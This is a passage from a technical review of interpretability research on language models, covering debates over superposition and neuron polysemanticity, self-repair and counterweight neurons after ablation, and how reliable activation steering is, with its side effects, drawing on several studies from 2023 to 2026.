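Even perfect features would not remove interference. In the three-concept example, pushing exactly along the French direction by 1 lowers the readout for colour from 1 to 0.5. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a related problem, which is that some features have large virtual weights to features that are never active alongside them. This may be because features communicate through a stream with too few dimensions to keep them separate. Such a connection normally does nothing, but a push could make it have an effect by activating a feature on text where it would otherwise be inactive.

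### The argument that researchers misread the evidence

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, helped find some of the classic evidence for superposition, but in October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread it. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

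The idea of superposition came from a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah saw a car signal spread into apparently unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form for superposition.

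Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which he blames on its architecture and on weak tools. He also retrained the network with more modern architectural features, keeping the model size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smallest versions should have combined unrelated concepts for lack of room. Instead they had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

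Cammarata proposes an alternative explanation he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original role to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, as two poles. About 90 per cent of poles had one main role, often with minor related ones. Another 7 per cent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

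Counting each pole separately is reasonable for describing a gated neuron, but it makes steering look simpler than it is. A neuron could have one role at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole, and both poles would count as clean. Raising its activation would strengthen the first role and, on text where the activation is negative, weaken the second.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on what counts as one job, and treats them as a rough indication. He thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many neurons pass a threshold.

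Other researchers were more sceptical. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Nanda also disputes the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent contradict each other less than they seem to, because identifying a neuron's main role is a small part of explaining how a model computes its answers.

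Image networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most, and found that the components gave more complete explanations that were easier to understand. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this is only weak evidence against a claim that newer architectures produce cleaner neurons.

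### What happens when the weak activations go

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The team first asked how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss was 2, for example, the probability that the model typically gives the correct token would fall from 0.135 to 0.128.

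Tigges and colleagues then looked for the roles of individual neurons. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones used it, and they grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had more, including a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare mode for "Tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations have a small number of roles, which a short description can cover.

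As a test of the descriptions, a language model used them to predict the neurons' behaviour. It could tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When its predictions replaced a neuron's strong activations, they repaired 73 per cent of the ablation damage that such a replacement could repair. AI agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

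The 92.2 per cent figure excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left intact, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12 per cent was enough to reach the same loss.

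inneratom-ai also repeated the test on 23 open models, each time allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 per cent. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

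Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to keep predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged, but more neurons in total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increases. Pushing one neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model therefore changes only one of several hundred thousand that matter on a given token. But a single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons, as the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement shows.

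None of these counts measures how many roles a neuron has, since each active neuron could have one role or several whether few or many are active. The router may also make neurons appear to have fewer roles than they do. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so they have fewer chances to respond to anything unrelated. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, since its routing depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

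### Looking at what neurons write

Much of the argument so far concerns what makes a neuron fire. In Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap instead ask what each neuron adds to the output. They address three common objections to studying neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that a model represents a concept differently in different layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They read the neurons' write vectors with the J-lens, then test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

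One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires when the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel, and also on a question about software called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but judged by its output it has one role, which is to add "John". An automatically generated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

The neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative, because its gate is open only then. An experimenter who raised its activation to strengthen this effect would instead suppress "John".

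Shone and Dunlap found real mixtures, in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once, in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. If the same rate applied to the verb-agreement circuit, about two or fewer of its 200 neurons would add an unrelated concept.

The number of neurons that appear to have mixed roles depends on the lens. The J-lens describes effects in terms of single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of a model. A neuron could therefore have mixed roles without appearing to if its second effect is a change of style or if it sits in an early layer.

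On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If it didn't, a write vector could mean one thing where the neuron adds it and another a few layers later. The finding also suggests that a write vector could be useful for steering at layers other than the neuron's own.

They largely accept the third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, but disagree about what follows from it. Models recall a fact through several paths at once, and the neurons on these paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers can therefore read from these neurons how the model arrives at the answer, even though no single neuron holds it.

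### One role at a time

A neuron can pass the test for unrelated concepts and still have several roles. If it promotes colour words in some texts and plural verbs in others, but never both together, Shone and Dunlap's count would show no mixture. A neuron's role can vary even though its write vector is fixed, because a gated neuron adds the vector on some texts and subtracts it on others, and because later layers can respond to different parts of the vector in different contexts. Someone who adds the vector at every position of every text needs to know about all of these roles. Turner and colleagues still describe neurons as polysemantic for this kind of reason, since each contributes to several parts of the computation, depending on the context.

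Goodfire replies that a neuron's rare roles are usually minor or related to its main one. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because an automated tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of them are most accurate in those ranges.

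This should help with steering, because a push strong enough to be useful usually moves the neuron into the range where its role is clearest. But the descriptions come from text that activates the neuron naturally, along with the other neurons that normally fire with it. A push strongly activates it on text where those other neurons may be silent, a situation that no catalogue of natural activations covers.

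The choice of text also limits the evidence more generally. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an account of a neuron should be judged by what it predicts about unfamiliar inputs, and suggests trying nonsense text, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. A neuron with one role on ordinary web text could have a different one on such inputs.

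A neuron with a clear role can also be too weak to control the behaviour. Suppose ten neurons, all clearly connected to Texas or its capital, each add 0.3 to the model's logit margin for "Austin" over "Dallas", for a total of 3. Ablating one lowers the margin to 2.7, which still makes "Austin" about 15 times as likely. To bring the margin to zero with that neuron alone, an experimenter would have to change its activation from a to −9a, if the effect stays linear that far. Some neurons do have enough influence within their normal range, such as the one that made Llama answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", but a neuron that is easy to interpret may not.

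Finally, neurons could be free of superposition while the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. She also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. With this method, the MLPs used fewer components than they have neurons.

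If Linsefors is right, even a neuron with a single role writes into a space shared by many concepts. When the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a length of 50, its component along a random direction is typically about 50/64, or 0.8. A push equal to the coherence budget adds another vector of length 50, so it shifts the readouts of nearly all unrelated concepts, each by a small amount, typically about 0.8.

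## Why pushing one unit can miss the intended behaviour

A strong push disturbs nearly every concept in the stream a little, but can leave the intended behaviour unchanged. The text may become incoherent before the behaviour appears, or the unit may write too late to affect it, detect the concept without producing it, or have a second role that interferes. Even a unit with a clear role and a measured effect can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Later layers may counteract the push, its effect may reverse on a new prompt, other parts of the model may maintain the old behaviour, or a stronger push may have a different effect from a weaker one.

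### Compensation by later layers

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the model's answer. One would expect its removal to cost at least 2, because later layers that use its output should also do worse. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that the loss is usually much smaller. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, and compared two numbers:

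direct effect = change in the answer's logit if later layers' outputs stay as they were

total effect = change in the answer's logit if later layers respond

The logit lens estimates the direct effect, and an ordinary ablation measures the total effect. For attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the logit lost to ablation. Removing a direct contribution of 2 would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

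Part of the response came from other attention layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, a compensation called the Hydra effect. Another part came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token. They lowered it less after an earlier layer stopped promoting that token.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair after removing whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda also found it after removing individual attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and noisy. They traced part of it to a small set of neurons that erase what earlier components wrote. Another part came from normalisation, because removing a component can reduce the magnitude of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

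*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these contributions in GPT-2 XL. With ten attention heads ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs that now contributed more to the answer. The rest came from normalisation and from heads that normally suppress the answer. The model also compensated when the researchers stored its weights at lower precision instead of ablating heads, so a permanent change to the weights can trigger the same compensation as an ablation.

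### Single neurons and their counterweights

Later components could produce this effect, usually called self-repair, by following a fixed rule rather than reacting to damage. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the answer's logit and a late MLP always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the unit adds. The net contribution is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. Removing the unit makes both terms zero, which lowers the logit by 0.6. The MLP's contribution rises from −1.4 to 0, which looks like repair even though the MLP has followed the same rule throughout.

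Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what happens, and they show it for single neurons. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. The team then gave these core neurons the activations they had on the partner statement:

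| Model | Core neurons | Margin before | Margin after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 |

Each margin is summed over a true statement and a false one. All the margins stayed positive, so the models still favoured the right verdict on average. An experimenter could therefore give the most important neuron exactly the activation that goes with the opposite answer and still fail to reverse the verdict.

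To see what later units do during such a change, Ahmad and colleagues moved the core neurons in steps. They describe each step by a number λ, which is +1 at the original activation, −1 at the partner's activation and 0 halfway between. A later unit's contribution to the verdict then follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the unit contributes −1 in the unmodified model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 2 after a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal.

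They tested 81 later directions, each a neuron or a similar direction taken from the weights. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The team had picked directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different among units in general.

The backup units' contributions changed smoothly between λ = 1 and λ = −1, then levelled off beyond −1. Lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range, though this does not rule out a gentle curve. A backup that switches on only after damage would instead contribute a constant amount until the core's signal fell below some level, and then much more.

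The same scale shows why ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The halfway point is 5, and one unit of λ changes the activation by 1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it at λ = −5, far beyond the value for a false statement. On the false statement, zero is at λ = +5, which strengthens the signal for "false". Zero ablation would therefore push both statements strongly towards "false" instead of removing the neuron's information about truth.

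Because of counterweights, pushing a unit can have less effect than the logit lens predicts from its write vector. The weights partly predict this, since the more closely the core's write vector matched what a later unit reads, the steeper that unit's slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But all of this evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether counterweights also weaken a push while the model generates a long text.

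The known remedy for ablation is to rank the components again after removing the most important ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified eight backup heads. When the method ablated heads one at a time in the intact model, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time. When it removed the three main heads first, this rose to 94 per cent. For steering, an experimenter could similarly look for counterweights while the push is active, then hold the largest ones at their original activations. That would turn a single-unit push into a push on several units, which can interact.

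### Prompts on which the push has the opposite effect

A push with a large average effect can still fail on a particular prompt. Suppose a unit's derivative is +0.3 on four prompts and −0.4 on a fifth. A push of 2 raises the behaviour measure by 0.6 on each of the first four and lowers it by 0.8 on the fifth. The average change of +0.32 doesn't show the drop on the fifth prompt.

Tan and colleagues examined this problem for steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) and concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough to be practically useful. They pointed out that people need steering for behaviour that a model does not normally produce, so success with behaviour it already shows is weak evidence that steering will work when it is needed.

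*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors from all seven types moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite. No prompt type was clearly best.

The study also found that steering worked better when the activation differences between paired prompts, which are averaged to make the steering vector, pointed in similar directions. If one pair gives (2, 3) and another gives (2, −3), the average is (2, 0), because the second entries, where the pairs differ most, cancel out. Experimenters can check how well the differences agree before steering. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of prompt were well separated.

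*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis by Braun, tested whether better training prompts would make steering vectors more reliable. Different prompts changed the vector's direction, but its overall performance stayed similar, and behaviours that were hard to steer remained so. Braun concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents those behaviours.

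These studies all used steering vectors. Their check does not apply directly to a unit's write vector, which does not come from averaging pairs of prompts. But the write vector's effect can vary just as much, because later layers use it differently depending on the prompt. The equivalent check is to compute the gradient separately for each prompt and count how often its sign is wrong. A high count could be a warning sign of reversals like those in Zhang's runs with averaged directions.

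### Predicting success from the logit lens

Billa's April 2026 study offers a forecast of which concepts will respond to steering at all, and at which layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies the logit lens to the stream at each layer and counts how often the top token is already the correct answer:

A_lin = (prompts where the lens gives the correct token) / (all prompts)

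For a second score, A_mlp, a small trained network corrects the stream before the lens is applied. If both scores are low, the stream does not yet contain the information, and Billa expects no method to work. If only A_mlp is high, the model has the information in a form that its output matrix cannot decode, and difference-in-means steering should fail. If A_lin is high, steering should work.

On sums such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma-2-2B, A_mlp was already 0.88 at layer 18, while A_lin was 0. By layer 23, A_lin had risen to 0.69. In another test, when Billa added a vector pointing from London to Paris at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, which is the middle of the model and a common default for steering.

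To measure the accuracy of the forecast, Billa used pairs of answers such as "hot" and "cold", and compared the highest A_lin at any layer with the largest gain in the target word's probability. Across five models and up to 24 pairs, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Pair of answers | Highest A_lin | Largest gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
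| Plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| Even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Solid / liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 |
| Singular / plural | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| Hot / cold | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| Loud / quiet | 0.01 | 0.000 |

Much of the correlation comes from pairs that score near zero on both measures. Among pairs with A_lin above 0.1, the level at which Billa considers steering likely to be viable, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. In Gemma, only five of the 12 pairs above 0.1 gained more than 0.1 in probability, and no pair below 0.1 gained more than 0.024. For that model at least, the score is much better at identifying pairs where steering will fail than pairs where it will work.

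Billa discusses two exceptions. The first is even and odd numbers, where the steering vector did not point towards the right word. When Billa projected it onto the vocabulary, "odd" ranked below 13,000th. The second is gender, where A_lin was 0.50 but the gain was only 0.012. Billa attributes the small gain to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. That is not convincing, since the probability could still have risen by about 0.6. Billa's table for Gemma also lists a much larger gain for gender, 0.151.

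The score A_lin worked well for choosing which layer to steer, provided the final layer, where the lens is unreliable, was excluded. For each of five broader concepts in Gemma, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.6 per cent of the best result from trying every layer. When the final layer was included, it had the highest score for geography, but steering there gave 0.1 per cent of the best result.

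Billa also examined individual prompts on which the model's top token did not match the target. A clustering algorithm sorted these failures into four types:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What characterises it | Billa's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The stream points away from the concept | Treat it as missing knowledge in the model |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements look like those of a success | Check whether the target ranks second to fifth |
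| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects | Try a neighbouring layer |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Little sensitivity and little sign of the concept | None; the model does not process the prompt |

The ranges cover only three groups of concepts, and the clusters were only moderately distinct. The advice for the most common type is also questionable. The stream might point away from "Paris" because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, but it could equally do so because the model strongly predicts another answer. A stronger push might work in the second case.

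*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) adapted Billa's framework to medical exam questions. For one type of error, A_mlp was above 0.8 but the linear score was only about 0.59, and fixed steering did not correct the model's mistakes. Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy on the test questions by 7.4 percentage points but required ten times as much computation.

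Billa tested difference-in-means vectors on single-token answers, so the forecast should not be used to rule out single neurons without testing them. In Llama 3.1 8B, A_lin stayed at zero for roughly the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers. Liu's operator neuron is in layer 19 of that model's 32, well within that range, but a score based on the next token would miss its delayed effect.

Another approach is to start steering and predict the result from the first few tokens. *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, from June 2026, used 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. It compared activations with and without steering early in each text, and trained a classifier to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. On new concepts the classifier scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1.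 An experimenter could use these predictions to stop many failing texts early, but a score of about 0.7 is too low to replace checking the output.

### Switching a language on without being able to remove it

If pushing along a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for that behaviour, at least on the tested prompts, but it may not be necessary. Removing the direction may have little effect if the model can produce the same behaviour in other ways. For example, disrupting a fact the model has learned usually requires changing many neurons.

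Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested both sides of this for output language, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find a language direction at each layer, Srivastav recorded activations on thousands of translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents. Of the principal components of these activations, Srivastav chose the one that best separated the two languages. With d as this direction, scaled to length one, and Δ as the average distance between the languages along it, steering changes the stream to

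h + αΔd

A push of α = 1 covers the average distance from one language to the other. In Qwen3.5-2B, a push of α = 5 at layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese when the prompts were in English, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random vector of the same length. In some larger Qwen models, however, random vectors also caused a noticeable shift from Chinese to English, so the comparison needs to be repeated for each model.

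Removing the language direction had much less effect. After Chinese prompts, the unsteered model wrote 89 per cent of its characters in Chinese. Ablating the direction in early and middle layers left this share almost unchanged, while ablating it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6 per cent, as the model wrote in English instead. Srivastav concludes that the direction is useful but is only one part of a broader representation of language.

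The two tests also differ in how far they move the stream, which weakens the contrast between them. The ablation sets the stream's position along d to the average over both languages. For a typical Chinese or English text, this moves the stream by about Δ/2, while a push of α = 5 moves it ten times as far. On the λ scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, the ablation reaches 0 and the push reaches about −9. The ablation may have failed partly because it moved the stream too little.

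The best layers to steer also varied, so a layer that works in one case can fail in another. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23. Switching from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and switching back worked best in the middle layers. Other models had different patterns.

Success also depended on the direction of the switch. Srivastav counted an output as successful if it was mostly in the target language and not too repetitive. In Qwen3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of outputs across all layers and strengths succeeded when the target was English, but only 6.6 per cent when it was Chinese. English was the easier target in all eight comparisons that involved it. Neither Chinese nor Spanish was consistently easier than the other.

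Changing the language also did not guarantee a useful answer. On 200 school science questions, Qwen3.5-2B produced these results:

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid final answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

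With moderate steering, accuracy fell mostly because the model gave answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5 per cent were correct. Strong steering would have scored higher on a test that counted only Chinese characters, even though the model answered no questions under it.

Combining steering with a direct request partly fixes this. On a separate set of prompts, asking for Chinese worked 83 per cent of the time, steering 90 per cent, and both together 95 per cent.

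Srivastav's direction combines the activity of many units, so none of these figures describes a single neuron. Liu's language neuron in Qwen3-4B can also switch the language on its own. An experimenter who finds such a neuron should not expect ablating it to prevent Chinese output, and should measure the best strength separately for each direction of the switch.

### One direction with several effects

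A stronger push does not always produce more of the same effect, although people usually assume it does. Hewitt calls this assumption "intensity as scaling", a phrase from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and the single vector for four tasks is a counterexample. A second assumption, "composition as addition", is that adding two vectors combines their effects. The pair whose sum steers for an unrelated third task is a counterexample.

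Ordinary nonlinear functions are enough to make the main effect of a push change as the push grows. Suppose two later neurons take input from a pushed direction. One promotes colour words by t − 1 once the push t exceeds 1, and the other promotes French words by 5(t − 4) once t exceeds 4. At t = 3, the push promotes colour words by 2 and French words by 0. At t = 6, it promotes colour words by 5 and French words by 10, so its main effect is now to promote French words.

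A similar threshold can make the sum of two vectors behave unexpectedly. If a later neuron needs an input above 1.5 and each vector provides 1, the neuron activates only when both are added. In Hewitt's experiment, the sum steers only for the third task, so the later layers must also cancel the first two effects.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent. The training objective favoured vectors that made the desired responses more likely, with a penalty based on KL divergence to limit other changes in the model's predictions. For the four-task experiment, he trained a single direction together with its four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and a language model judged the result. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because unsteered responses were already mildly positive, which would have made success at positive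 sentiment harder to see.

Hewitt argues that steering vectors trained by gradient descent are no less natural than difference-in-means vectors or sparse-autoencoder features. He is answering the objection that gradient descent can find unusual directions that the model would never use on its own, and that these may reveal little about directions that represent real concepts. He replies that an average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that the trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. He invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples.

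The reply is a strong argument against treating linearity as a rule, because the trained counterexamples show that the rule has exceptions. It does not settle how often the problem occurs, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The counterexamples and a neuron's write vector both come from gradient descent, but the counterexamples were trained to steer four tasks at four strengths, while the write vector was trained to help predict text.

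The direct evidence for single neurons is more reassuring. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues measured agree with the almost linear responses in Zhang and Wang's tests, but both studies' results come from neurons that stayed close to their natural activations. The practical remedy is to test the exact strength and combination of units one intends to use, with a measure that would also detect an unrelated behaviour. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post from November 2024, similarly recommended that researchers look beyond linear methods and publish examples where their own methods fail.

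## Side effects on other behaviour

Steering that produces the intended behaviour usually changes other behaviour too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored three models on 67 behaviours while steering them towards one of those behaviours at a time. On average, each steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 of the other 66, depending on the model. This happens partly because a vector that points towards one concept usually also points slightly towards others.

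### Overlap between directions

Later layers read the stream along many directions, and a write vector is rarely perpendicular to all of them. Suppose v is the write vector of a unit that promotes colour words, and f is a direction that later layers use to select French. Both have length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. A push of strength 10 along v then changes the reading along f by

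10 × 0.2 = 2

This change is as large as a deliberate push of 2 towards French. If a change of 1.5 is enough to switch the language, the model will name the colour of the sky in French. At strength 5 the change is 1, so the answer stays in English.

Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, but a cosine of 0.2 is about 12 times what is typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

An experimenter who knows f can push along v − 0.2f instead, although this corrected vector no longer belongs to a single unit. The correction leaves the reading along f unchanged and reduces the push along v by only 4 per cent. With a cosine of 0.9, the reduction would be 81 per cent, so the push would have to be about five times as strong to compensate. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects several overlapping directions together. Even for its most entangled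 set of directions, the correction did not measurably reduce fluency compared with uncorrected steering.

Removing the overlap between v and f does not remove every side effect, because later layers can turn a push along v into a change along f. Suppose v is perpendicular to f, but a later neuron's activation rises by 0.3 for each unit of push along v. If that neuron's write vector has a component of 0.5 along f, a push of 10 raises its activation by 3, which adds 1.5 along f. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular to each other did not stop them from interfering.

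Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn the idea of overlap into a measure. If h is the original activation vector and x the steered one, both scaled to length one, then

collateral damage = average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The average covers all meaningful directions f other than the target. Nobody has a complete list of these, so the team estimates the matrix Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. This gives more weight to changes along directions where activations are usually large. For example, if a stream has two entries that vary independently around zero, with average squares of 9 and 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 2.25 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second.

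In Qwen2.5-14B, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. However, the comparison included many steering strengths, and a stronger push in any direction tends to increase the damage and lower accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure can identify the less harmful of two equally strong pushes.

### Anthropic's study of bias features

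Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was an early systematic test of the side effects of steering with single features. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, one at a time, at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and a set of biomedical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy changed relatively little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range. These limits are approximate because the team tested only nine strengths.

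Even within this range, some features had unexpected effects. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, although the feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration. Steering the immigration feature changed the selection of those answers by only 3.9 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated.

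Some side effects were useful. Raising a feature for "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

The study tested only 29 features out of millions, and only on multiple-choice questions. Steering was also active while the model read each question, so some effects may come from the model interpreting the question differently. In preliminary tests, prompting had side effects comparable to those of feature steering, so the problem may not be specific to steering.

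### Predicting which behaviours will change

Ong and colleagues asked whether an experimenter could predict side effects without steering. They first measured the effects in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B so that they could check predictions against them. They studied 67 behaviours, including using analogies, asking for clarification and explaining code. Difference-in-means vectors reliably steered 52 of them in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

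For each vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths that kept the text coherent, with four samples per strength. A language model then scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(average slope of j's score against strength) × (width of the range of strengths)

The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small control test, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance, so many of the side effects are versions of the same change. For example, a vector that makes answers longer and more explanatory also tends to add examples and make advertising copy less punchy.

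The size of a side effect depended more on the behaviour affected than on the behaviour steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15 per cent. The direction of the effect depended on the combination of the two. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite directions in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours in which both were significant.

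The cosine between two steering vectors, a common check, can't predict such reversals because it is the same in both orders. It explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 per cent.

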